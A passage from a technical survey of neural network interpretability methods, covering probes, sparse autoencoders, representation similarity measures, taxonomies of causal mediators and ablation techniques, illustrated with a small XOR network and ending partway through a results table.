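Sceptics of the October essay mostly dispute its importance. Potts called it little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but not a reason to change his views much. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, since labelling a neuron is a small part of explaining how hundreds of thousands of them combine. Cammarata accepts that how much these combinations matter is an open question.

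The evidence now favours treating neurons in language models as usable units, an approach many researchers had given up on, but not as the only units. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen without labelled examples steered open models about as well as trained methods did. These neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

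### Subnetworks: training with sparse weights

If too many neurons take part in each prediction, one response is to train a network in which only a few can. Räuker and colleagues report that researchers can already sometimes remove almost 99% of a network's weights with little loss of performance. However, one study they cite dissected pruned networks and found their individual neurons no easier to interpret.

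In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead imposed sparsity throughout training. After each update, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer entries as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few input and output connections, which makes it hard for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

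The team trained these small transformers on Python code and wrote simple tasks for them, such as closing a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well, holding every other node at its average value. On these tasks, the sparse models needed circuits about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

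In the quotation-mark circuit, one MLP neuron in the first layer detects that a token is a quotation mark of either kind, and a second separates single marks from double ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The researchers also tested this explanation by removing the circuit's nodes from the intact model, and performance on the task collapsed.

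A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of equal ability, partly because today's chips gain little speed from zeros scattered among the weights. Making a model of fixed size sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had not kept circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and frontier models have many thousands of times more.

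Another limitation is that the method produces a new, readable network, whereas most people want to understand a network that already exists. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside "bridges", small maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. They describe these results as preliminary. For now, the sparse models are most useful as evidence that a transformer can carry out some tasks in simple, understandable steps, and as a source of known circuits for testing other methods.

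### Representations: probes and their controls

A linear probe takes the vector of activations h and predicts whether a property is present:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher collects activations for labelled inputs, fits w and b on some of them, and measures accuracy on the rest. Barez and colleagues describe a surge of such studies between 2016 and 2019, which tested whether layers encoded properties such as sentence length and syntactic categories. Some later work used the probe's weights to find which neurons encoded a property.

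A probe can reach high accuracy because the layer presents the property clearly or because the probe is flexible enough to learn almost any labelling. The XOR network illustrates the second case. Its hidden layer maps the four inputs to three distinct points, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). These don't lie on one line, so a straight line can split them into any two groups. A linear probe will therefore decode OR perfectly, but it will do just as well on labels assigned to the three points at random.

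Hewitt and Liang turned this worry into a test in 2019. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, fixed once and for all, which a probe can learn only by memorising. They define a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the control, its accuracy is very little evidence about the layer. If it scores 70% on the control, much more of its accuracy can be attributed to the layer. In the control-task experiments, probes with a hidden layer tended to be less selective than linear ones. In the XOR example the selectivity is zero, so the perfect score for OR is not evidence of specialisation.

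Besides control tasks, which change the labels, an untrained network is a useful baseline, because even an untrained network passes on a good deal of information about its input. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a brain-scanning study in which a statistical error made a dead fish appear to respond to human emotions. They report that attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against an explicit alternative account of the computation.

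### Concept vectors

A probe's weights also define a direction, which can be used as a concept vector to test how a concept affects the network's output. In the best-known version, which Kim and colleagues published in 2018, a researcher gathers images of a concept such as stripes and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the stripes. The concept's score is the share of zebra pictures for which moving the activations a small step along v would raise the network's score for "zebra". Repeating the procedure with random images in place of the stripes shows how high the concept's score gets by chance.

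The method lets a user study a concept that nobody built into the network, using a few dozen examples. But several directions may separate the examples equally well and have different effects on the output, so the best direction for detecting a concept may not be a good one for changing it. In the XOR network, both h₁ and h₁ − h₂ separate the inputs where OR is true from the one where it is false. A step of (1, 0) along the first raises the output by 1. A step of (1, −1) along the second raises it by 3, because it also lowers h₂, which carries AND. Part of the apparent effect of OR is therefore an effect of AND.

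### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors require a researcher to name the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders look for directions without labels, which is why they became the main tool of people who accepted superposition. In symbols, an autoencoder computes feature strengths f from an activation vector a, then a reconstruction â from f:

f = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Df + c

E, D, b and c are learned, and each column of D is one feature's direction. Training minimises

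‖a − â‖² + λ Σfᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero. An autoencoder with three entries in its list could recover each of the three overlapping features described earlier whenever that feature appeared alone. A researcher then labels each feature by examining the inputs that activate it.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption, one of the known failures. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with L" and another, at right angles to it, for "lion", both of length 1. On the word "lion", an autoencoder whose features matched these directions would activate both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Tilting the "lion" feature to point along the sum of the two directions lowers the penalty, because a single activation of √2 then reconstructs the same vector for about 1.41λ. The "starts with L" feature then does not activate on "lion",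 and a researcher who trusts its label will miss the exception.

Barez and colleagues also list features that never activate, duplicate features, and splitting, in which a larger autoencoder breaks one feature into several narrower ones. Instability may be the most serious problem for anyone hoping to find a network's true parts. If the network had one correct list of features and the method found it, the random starting point for training should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that only about 30% of the features matched when they trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points.

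Simpler tools have also matched or outperformed autoencoders in some tests. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in 2025 that classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, so researchers can trace circuits through neurons without training a second network. This removes one of the main reasons to use autoencoders in MLP layers, but not in the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own.

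Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose networks fully into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a substantial move over the previous year towards work likely to help safety within 18 months, motivated partly by the needs of current safety work. Autoencoders keep one advantage over probes because they can find features nobody thought to look for. When the concept is known and labelled examples exist, a probe is usually the better choice.

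### Comparing representations

To test whether two layers or two networks represent the same things, researchers compare their patterns of activation over a shared set of inputs, because individual neurons in one need not correspond to neurons in the other. Different similarity measures give different results because each is unaffected by different changes to the activations.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted combination of neurons in each layer such that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible, then for the next best pair, and so on. Averaging the squared correlations gives a score from 0 to 1. Any reversible linear remixing of a layer's neurons leaves the score unchanged. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores only rotations and overall changes of scale. In its linear form, with X and Y the two tables of activations after subtracting each neuron's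 average,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more.

Both measures are easy to work out for the XOR network's hidden layer, (h₁, h₂), over its four inputs:

| Compared with (h₁, h₂) | CCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| The same layer rewritten as (OR, AND) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| The hidden layer of the second XOR network | 0.50 | 0.04 |

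CCA gives the original and rewritten layers a similarity score of 1 because (OR, AND) is an invertible linear transformation of h₁ and h₂. CKA gives a lower score because the transformation stretches some directions more than others.

In the second row, the two networks solve the same task, and a linear readout recovers XOR perfectly from either layer. CCA gives 0.50 because one combination, XOR, matches exactly and the other doesn't match at all. CKA gives a score near zero even though both layers encode XOR, because it mostly compares the largest variations in each layer, and these are unrelated. About 91% of the variation in the first layer reflects how many inputs are 1, apart from XOR, and nothing in the second layer corresponds to this.

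Both scores are valid, but for different purposes. A measure that ignores remixing is useful for checking whether further training has changed what a linear readout can recover, but not for checking whether labels for individual neurons still apply. CCA also needs many test inputs. A layer with at least as many neurons as there are test inputs can usually reproduce any pattern over those inputs, so CCA will score almost any two such layers as identical.

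## Other ways to divide the methods, tested on hard cases

Probes and similarity measures both apply to a whole layer, but researchers use them to answer different questions about it. Several surveys sort methods by something other than the part of the network they explain.

### By question and by form of explanation

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) classify explanations by the question each one answers. An explanation of processing answers why a particular input led to a particular output, and they compare it to a trace of a program's execution. An explanation of representation answers what information the network contains, and they compare it to a program's internal data structures. A separate category covers networks designed to explain themselves, for example by giving a sentence of reasons with each answer.

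The two questions require different ways of handling a network's size. ResNet, a well-known image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture. To explain its processing, a researcher has to reduce those operations to something simpler, either a model that imitates the network or a map of the pixels that mattered. To explain its representations, a researcher can study its roughly 100 layers, each with between 64 and 2,048 channels. Gilpin and colleagues divide work on representations into studies of layers, of individual units and of directions. They used this division by part four years before the survey by Räuker and colleagues, but only for work on representations and without categories for weights or subnetworks. They put pruning, which leaves a smaller network inside the original, under individual units.

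Processing and representation are hard to separate when an explanation refers to the network's internals. For example, "h₂ detects when both inputs are 1, and the output then drops by 2" describes what h₂ contains and helps explain why the input (1, 1) gives 0. The distinction is more useful for choosing a test. Gilpin and colleagues suggest checking an imitation model against the original network, and checking a claim about a representation on a substitute task, such as using a neuron to pick out labelled objects. Success on a substitute task, like high probe accuracy, is not evidence about processing.

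Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, objected that this scheme groups unlike methods together. Its imitation models include both LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, and rule extraction, which usually yields if-then rules for the entire network. Their own scheme has three axes. The first separates passive methods, which study a trained network, from active ones, which change the architecture or the training (in effect, post hoc and intrinsic). The second is the type of explanation, in rising order of explanatory power: similar examples, attribution to input features, meanings for hidden neurons or layers, and logical rules. The third ranges from local explanations of one prediction, through semi-local ones, to global explanations of the whole network.

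The axes give 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 combinations, and ten of them have no methods in the survey's overview table. The survey suggests such gaps as ideas for future work. Influence functions fit none of the four rows in the part-based scheme, but here they are classified as passive, local explanations by example. However, the axes barely distinguish methods by the part of the network they explain. Neurons and layers share one type of explanation, while concept vectors count as attribution because they score how much a concept matters to a prediction.

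The ranking by explanatory power also rests on the debatable standard that an explanation should ideally be a logical rule or convertible into one. Under the 2020 survey's definition, the source code of Linux is interpretable even though it might overwhelm a developer. For Gilpin and colleagues, by contrast, a list of every operation in a network would be perfectly complete, but an explanation also has to be simple enough for a person to understand.

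### By causal mediator

In a survey first released in 2024 and published in a journal in March 2026, Mueller and colleagues sort methods by mediator, the component or direction through which an input's effect on the output passes. Their types are full layers, neurons and sets of neurons, attention heads, directions and larger subspaces, and non-linear mediators. This looks much like a list of parts, but a part is a mediator only if some of the input's effect passes through it, which excludes a frivolous neuron.

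The measure is the indirect effect, which is the output when the mediator z has its natural value minus the output after a researcher sets z to another value, z₂. The result depends on what the researcher counts as a mediator, as the XOR network shows. For the input (1, 1), where the output is 0, the researcher replaces internal values one at a time with those from the input (0, 1). The researcher can describe the hidden layer by its neurons, h₁ and h₂, or by the directions OR = h₁ − h₂ and AND = h₂.

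| Value replaced | Value held fixed | New output | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁: 2 → 1 | h₂ = 1 | −1 | 1 |
| h₂: 1 → 0 | h₁ = 2 | 2 | −2 |
| OR: 1 → 1 | AND = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND: 1 → 0 | OR = 1 | 1 | −1 |

The effects of the two neurons add up to −1, the effect of replacing the whole layer, and so do the effects of the two directions. The neurons seem to have opposing effects, while AND accounts for the whole effect when the layer is divided into directions. AND has the same value as h₂ on every input, but its effect is half as large because holding OR fixed while AND falls also lowers h₁ from 2 to 1.

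Finer mediators are more precise, but there are more of them. A model has few enough layers that even a slow method can test them all, but each layer carries many features, so intervening on a layer often has side effects. Attention heads are finer than layers and still easy to list, and neurons are finer still. Directions can match concepts that no single neuron isolates, but there are infinitely many directions to search. Non-linear mediators widen the search further. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions to describe.

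The number of candidates determines how to search. If the list is finite, a researcher can intervene on each candidate and keep those with the largest effects. This exhaustive search needs no theory of how the model works, but it takes at least one run per candidate, and there are soon too many sets of candidates to test. Gradient-based approximations are much faster, though Mueller and colleagues do not count them as strictly causal.

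For larger or infinite spaces, researchers can use optimisation instead. Supervised versions, such as probes and learned masks, require labelled data or a hypothesis about the mechanism, and that hypothesis can be wrong. Researchers studying a model that plays the board game Othello first looked for a record of black and white pieces, but later work found that the model represented them as "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", switching with every turn. Unsupervised versions, such as sparse autoencoders, avoid that kind of mistake, but what they find may only correlate with the behaviour, so it needs a separate causal test.

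### By task and method

Two large works from 2026 give more weight to the method. Barez and colleagues organise most of their survey by task, such as extracting features, discovering circuits or tracing behaviour to training data, and group the methods under each task. They call an analysis mechanistic if it works on a model's internals and supports causal claims through intervention. A probe alone does not meet this definition, but it can become part of a mechanistic analysis when a researcher intervenes along the direction it found, so its category depends on how it is used. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) divides the field into inherent, post hoc and mechanistic approaches. Pictures of attention patterns are also hard to classify under this division, because they can be plain observation or one step in a mechanistic analysis.

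Barez and colleagues treat the quality of evidence separately and propose five dimensions for evaluating mechanistic claims. The other schemes lack this, since sorting by part or by method puts careful and careless studies in the same category. They also describe six research orientations, including ambitious and pragmatic work, which can use the same method. Google DeepMind's team moved between these two orientations in 2025.

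Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, built their classification for AI agents to use. Their system proposes hypotheses about how models work and tests them with a library of 32 methods, which they sort into eleven families:

| Family | What its methods do |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | translate an internal vector into the words it favours |
| Magnitude analysis | rank components by the size of their weights or activations |
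| Representation and parameter analysis | express a concept as a direction in the activations, or a learned behaviour as a change in the weights |
| Probing | predict a labelled property from activations |
| Feature dictionary learning | rewrite activations as a sparse sum of learned features |
| Gradient detection | estimate the output's sensitivity to each component |
| Causal attribution | ablate or replace a value and measure the result |
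| Circuit discovery | search for a small set of connections that reproduces a behaviour |
| SHAP | divide credit for an output among the input features |
| Neural feature learning | find the directions that a trained network emphasises |
| Multimodal-specific methods | describe visual units in words |

Most of the families are named after an operation, but SHAP is a particular technique and the last family is defined by a kind of data. This inconsistency does little harm here, because every method comes with code, instructions and a list of common failures. In one test, agents had to reproduce 16 papers knowing only the claim to be checked. Human experts scored Mechanist between 83% and 92% on four aspects of reliability, roughly 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code, a general-purpose agent. When one experiment called for an unusual steering method, Mechanist used it, while Claude Code substituted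 a more common one. But Mechanist also has dedicated stages for verifying and revising its work, so the comparison does not show how much the library contributed.

Wang and colleagues also compiled a database of about 13,000 studies, labelled by object of study, application and method. Users can search it by any of the three, whereas a survey has to put its chapters in one order.

### Five hard cases

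The part-based and mediator-based schemes are close enough to compare directly. Five cases test them.

| Case | By part (Räuker and colleagues) | By mediator (Mueller and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| An attention head | representations or subnetworks | attention heads |
| A sparse-autoencoder feature | representations, near concept vectors | directions |
| A weight mask that yields a subnetwork | weights, though the result is a subnetwork | a way of searching, not a mediator |
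| The ablation of a direction | ablation under neurons, the direction under representations | directions, with ablation as the intervention |
| A weight component that spans several heads | weights, but no method that fits | no place |

An attention head is hard to place in the part-based scheme because it can be described as a set of weights, an attention pattern, or a vector added to the residual stream. The survey's entry for tokens and attention covers the pattern, while a study that treats the head as one node of a circuit belongs under subnetworks. Mueller and colleagues give heads their own category, and a head can be a useful unit to study. When Wang and colleagues' system zeroed one head in Pythia-1B, a small language model, accuracy at reporting a character's mistaken belief fell from 86% to 34%, while accuracy at stating the actual fact remained at 71%. The head may also have other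 functions, since Mueller and colleagues report that heads are almost always polysemantic. They also report that other heads may compensate when a researcher ablates one.

Both schemes can classify a sparse-autoencoder feature, but only loosely. The feature's strength passes through a ReLU, so it is not a purely linear reading of the activations, and Mueller and colleagues stretch the word "direction" to cover such cases. Crosscoders, a related tool, learn features across several layers, so no single layer's representation contains such a feature. Fitting a feature into either scheme is also not evidence that it is one of the network's own parts because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out, these features are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity.

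Almost every scheme classifies masking and pruning differently. Räuker and colleagues put weight masking under weights, and Gilpin and colleagues put pruning under units. The 2020 survey by Zhang and colleagues includes a method that learns a gate for each channel and closes as many as it can without changing the prediction for one image. They classify it under logical rules but concede that its result is "more of an activation pattern than a real explanation". Mueller and colleagues treat a mask as a way to search, and the components it selects, such as neurons or heads, as the mediators.

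A single weight is an unusual mediator because its value is the same for every input, but the product carried along its edge does vary. In the XOR network, the edge from h₂ to y carries −2h₂, and masking the weight has the same effect as setting that product to zero. In a transformer, the same weight acts at every token position, so masking it changes many such products at once.

The mediator scheme works best for the ablation of a direction. The direction is z, and ablation is one choice of z₂. The part-based table lists ablation only under neurons, although it can be applied to other targets. Mueller and colleagues cite a comparison in which ablating sparse features was significantly more effective than ablating neurons, so an entry for "ablation" should name its target.

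Neither scheme can classify weight components. Some recent methods write all of a network's weights as a sum of these components, and one component may run through several heads. Suppose that the XOR network's weight of −2 were the sum of −1.5 from one component and −0.5 from another. Neither component would be a subset of the weights, because each would contain only part of that weight, and a mask that keeps or drops whole weights could not separate them. Mueller and colleagues come closest when they discuss clusters of parameters and propose looking for sets of components that cross layers, but those are groups of whole items. Mechanist's library includes something more similar, the task vector, which is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and, like a weight component, is added to other weights.

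*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) uses walks as its basic unit instead of a list of part types. A walk is a path from input to output through one neuron in each layer. Every walk gets a positive or negative share of relevance, the shares add up to 1, and the relevance of any set of neurons is the total for the walks that pass through it. The XOR network has four walks. If the two through h₁ had shares 0.6 and 0.3, and the two through h₂ had 0.3 and −0.2, then h₁ would have relevance 0.9 and h₂ would have 0.1. The scores in each layer add up to 1, so they can be compared across layers.

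The framework takes the neuron as its basic unit, so it covers sets of neurons of any size. It also covers single weights, since a weight joins two neurons in neighbouring layers. It does not cover a direction, which is a weighted mixture of neurons, or a component that includes only part of a weight.

### Whether the unit must come first

Every scheme may require such a choice. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that researchers must decide which aspect of a network to study before analysing it, and that even unsupervised methods rely on assumptions about which components to study. On this view, a good classification should fix the unit of explanation first, because results about different units are not directly comparable. In the XOR table, for example, one analyst could report that two neurons have opposite effects and another that only AND matters,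 and both would have measured correctly.

Loose vocabulary makes this worse. Joshi and colleagues point out that "feature" can mean a neuron, a direction, an element of an autoencoder's dictionary or a node in a circuit, and trace the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Few studies test this disagreement, since most compare a new method only with others that use the same kind of mediator, according to Mueller and colleagues. Software also contributes, because some popular tools make it easy to intervene on neurons, heads and layers but offer less help with arbitrary directions.

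The reply is that nobody yet knows the right units, and much of the research aims to find them. Mueller and colleagues think that better mediators almost certainly remain undiscovered. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* reports that in many cases the units that affect behaviour are products of a "filler" vector and a "role" vector. In "the dog chased the cat", one vector would stand for the dog and another for being the subject, and multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other would represent the dog as subject. None of the earlier schemes lists such products, although they might count as subspaces. Someone who had settled on single neurons in advance would have had little reason to look for them.

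Fixing the unit makes sense for a single experiment, because an indirect effect is undefined until someone chooses z. The case is much weaker for a classification, which has to cover experiments that chose different units. A closed list of units goes out of date whenever researchers propose a new unit, as they did with the weight component. A list of operations should last longer, because people can ablate kinds of parts that nobody had thought of in 2022. A classification would probably last longest if it recorded the operation and the unit separately and left the list of units open.

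Mueller and colleagues propose four criteria for judging which units are better. A good mediator should give explanations that use little of the network, cover a wide range of data, pick out only the behaviour of interest and remain faithful to the original model. The criteria have to be applied together, since treating the whole network as one mediator would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing. In the XOR network, the OR and AND directions do better than the neurons on the first criterion, because moving between (1, 1) and (0, 1) changes one direction but both neurons, and no other change of input favours the neurons. The directions still have the disadvantage that the analyst had to supply their coefficients.

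## Ablation: removing a part and choosing what replaces it

An indirect effect depends on which component researchers change and the new value they give it. In ablation, the new value should carry none of the component's normal information, and researchers measure how much worse the network performs with it. Machine-learning papers also use "ablation" for retraining a system without one of its features, but interpretability researchers leave the rest of the network unchanged.

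Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the result the ablation loss gap. For a network M and a component A,

Δ = P(M with A ablated) − P(M)

where P is the average loss on a chosen task. They measure loss against the intact network's own outputs, not against the correct answers. P(M) is then zero and the gap is never negative. With correct answers as the standard, the gap can fall below zero, because a network sometimes does a task better without one of its parts.

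### Why some value must take the part's place

Later components need a part's value as an input, so a researcher cannot just take the part out. Deleting a neuron from the code, or a head's term from the residual stream, has the same effect as setting its value to 0.

Zero is often a meaningful value for a neuron rather than a neutral one. In the XOR network, h₁ is 0 on the input (0, 0). If a researcher sets h₁ to 0 on the input (1, 1), h₂ stays at 1, which it reaches only when both inputs are 1. The two values are now inconsistent, and the output is −2, which the intact network never produces. Part of this error comes from losing the information h₁ carried, and part comes from the inconsistency.

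Zero comes closest to a true "off" value in networks trained with dropout, a technique that sets random neurons to 0 during training so that the network learns to work without them. Li and Janson point out that dropout also tends to spread the same computation over many components. Dropout would therefore make zero ablation a more accurate measure of each component's effect, but make the network harder to divide into specialised parts.

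### The main replacement values

In the table, A(x) is the component's normal value on the input x, and X′ is another input drawn at random from the same task.

| Method | Value that replaces A(x) | Total? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | yes |
| Mean | E[A(X′)], the average over the task's inputs | yes |
| Resample | A(X′), the value on a random other input | yes |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), the value on a chosen partner of x | no |
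| Gaussian noise | A(x) + Z, where Z is random with mean 0 and variance σ² | no |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that makes the gap smallest | yes |

An ablation is total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input x, and partial otherwise. Adding noise is partial because the result still depends on the original value. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the partner π(x) usually shares most of its words with x.

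A common test of counterfactual ablation uses sentences such as "After Ann and Ben reached the park, Ann threw the ball to", which a language model should complete with "Ben". The partner sentence is the same except that random names replace the originals. This removes the information the task needs and leaves nearly everything else unchanged. Finding a good partner sentence takes ingenuity, and for some tasks none exists. To study the word "not", for example, a researcher might pair a sentence with its negation, but the extra word shifts every later word by one position, so the replacement values come from the wrong words. Terminology varies, and some papers call counterfactual ablation "resample ablation".

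The methods can give very different results even when the part is a single number. Suppose the part is 1 or 3 with equal probability, the network outputs the square of that value, and the loss is the squared error against the intact output.

| Method | Replacement | New output | Loss if the part was 1 | Loss if the part was 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 81 | 41 |
| Mean | 2 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 17 |
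| Resample | 1 or 3 | 1 or 9 | 0 or 64 | 64 or 0 | 32 |
| Optimal | √5 ≈ 2.24 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The best single output is 5, the average of 1 and 9, which requires setting the part to √5. Replacing the part with its mean gives an output of 4, because squaring the average of two different numbers gives less than averaging their squares.

The partial methods can give almost any gap. Gaussian noise gives a gap of 20σ² + 3σ⁴, which is 0.2 for σ = 0.1, 23 for σ = 1 (the part's own standard deviation) and 423 for σ = 3. Counterfactual ablation gives a gap of 64 if each input's partner always has the other value, and 0 if it always has the same value.

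If the output were instead a multiple of the part, c·A, the mean would be the optimal constant. The gaps would then follow a simple pattern:

- mean: c² × variance of A
- zero: c² × (variance of A + square of its mean)
- resample: 2c² × variance of A

The XOR network's output is linear in h₂, with c = −2. Over the four inputs, h₂ has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875, so the gaps are 0.75 for mean ablation, 1 for zero ablation and 1.5 for resampling. Li and Janson accordingly describe optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to non-linear networks. When the output is not linear in the ablated part, mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation, as Morcos and colleagues found in image classifiers in 2018.

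### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two kinds. Deletion removes information about the input that later computation needed, and spoofing inserts false information. A spoofed value may lead the network to process the input as though it were a different one, or it may conflict with the intact components and put later layers into a state that no training input produced.

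They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, always answers with full confidence, and relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. If that component carried no information, a sensible network would give each label a probability of one half. The loss, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher inserts the component's value from the other input, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

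To measure how much the network relies on a component's information, a researcher needs to isolate the effect of deletion. All total methods delete everything the component carried about the input, so if one raises the loss more than another, Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing. In the example with squares, the excess over the optimal gap is 25 for zero, 1 for the mean and 16 for resampling. Li and Janson do not claim that the optimal gap, also 16, comes from deletion alone, since a component might have no value that is free of misleading content.

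Spoofing is related to the more familiar worry that interventions push a network outside its normal range of activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple geometric setting, copying single coordinates between natural activations must produce unnatural ones if a researcher tries enough combinations. In the small XOR network, for example, the hidden layer takes only the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), but copying h₁ from the first into the third gives (0, 1), which it never takes naturally.

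Li and Janson think this worry is both too strict and too lenient. The neurons in a layer are so closely related that changing almost any one creates a combination the network has never formed, yet many such changes are harmless. A natural value can also lead to a wrong output if it belongs to a different input. In the example with squares, √5 never occurs naturally but gives a loss of 16, while the only natural values, 1 and 3, each give a loss of 32.

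### Why the optimal constant gives the smallest gap

The proof is short and does not depend on the network or the loss.

1. For any constant a, let g(a) be the average loss when a replaces the component's value on every input.
2. The optimal constant a* is by definition the one that makes g smallest, so g(a*) ≤ g(a) for every a.
3. A total method picks its replacement without regard to the input. Among the runs in which it happens to pick a, the inputs are therefore a fair sample of the task, and the average loss over those runs is g(a).
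4. The gap for the whole method is an average of such values g(a), weighted by how often the method picks each a. An average can't be smaller than the smallest value that g ever takes, which is g(a*).

In the example, resampling picks 1 or 3 with equal probability. Since g(1) and g(3) are both 32, their average is also 32. Step 3 fails for partial methods because their replacement depends on the input, which is how light Gaussian noise can achieve a gap of 0.2.

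No formula gives a* for a real network. Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent, so the optimal gaps they report are upper estimates of the true minimum.

### What Li and Janson found in GPT-2

They first applied the methods to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on the name-completion task described above. They ablated each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in turn.

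| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

For a typical component, using a better constant removes about two thirds of the gap under mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the gap under zero ablation. The ablation method also changes which components look important. Optimal ablation ranks them similarly to counterfactual ablation, while zero ablation ranks them quite differently.

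The high correlation counts in favour of optimal ablation only if counterfactual ablation is a good standard. One reason Li and Janson give for thinking it is one is that a partner sharing most of its words with the original seldom creates contradictions. But they also argue that their own method is better, because counterfactual ablation removes less information and still produces a higher loss, which they take as evidence of spoofing. The averages in the table are consistent with this. The median component has nearly the same gap under both methods, but the average gap is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation, so a minority of components must have far larger counterfactual gaps. These may be the components that carry names, since supplying a wrong name should raise the loss more than supplying none.

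The second experiment was a search for circuits, small sets of connections that can be kept while the rest are ablated without changing the model's predictions much. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads, MLP layers, input and output. With 1,000 of them kept, the difference from the full model's predictions was 32% lower under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

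Circuits that earlier researchers had traced by hand also did better under optimal ablation. On the name task, when the search used one of the other methods, it found circuits that were smaller than the hand-traced one and had gaps 84–85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the hand-traced one by only 29%. Li and Janson infer that the older methods had made good circuits look bad.

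This evidence is weaker than it looks because the search trains the constants together with the circuit, so the constants help make the small circuit work. Li and Janson concede that their method may elicit mechanisms that the intact model did not use for the task, though they doubt that a model would contain many unused mechanisms for a complex task. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews a similar debate about copying values along a single direction. One group showed that this intervention can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, and another disputed how common this is.

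In a third experiment, Li and Janson replaced Gaussian noise with an optimal constant in a test of where GPT-2 XL stores facts. In the original test, Meng and colleagues added noise with three times the normal standard deviation to the words that name a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restored one group of components at a time to see which brought back the right answer. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2% for any group of five attention layers with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The constant therefore gives a more sharply localised result, though not necessarily a more accurate one.

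### Peak ablation

Training a constant for every component takes a lot of compute. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed using the value that a neuron takes most often, which requires less compute to find. Their method, peak ablation, sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and replaces each activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin.

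Pochinkov and colleagues suppose that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant to it. Replacing the neuron's activation with any constant removes its information, but a constant far from the default also adds noise to everything downstream. This resembles the distinction between deletion and spoofing. For most of the neurons they examined, activations clustered symmetrically around zero, so the peak and mean of the distribution were both close to zero. A minority had differently shaped distributions, including some with two peaks.

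They ablated randomly chosen neurons in the attention heads of four transformers, in steps of 10%. The table shows accuracy with half of these neurons ablated.

| | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
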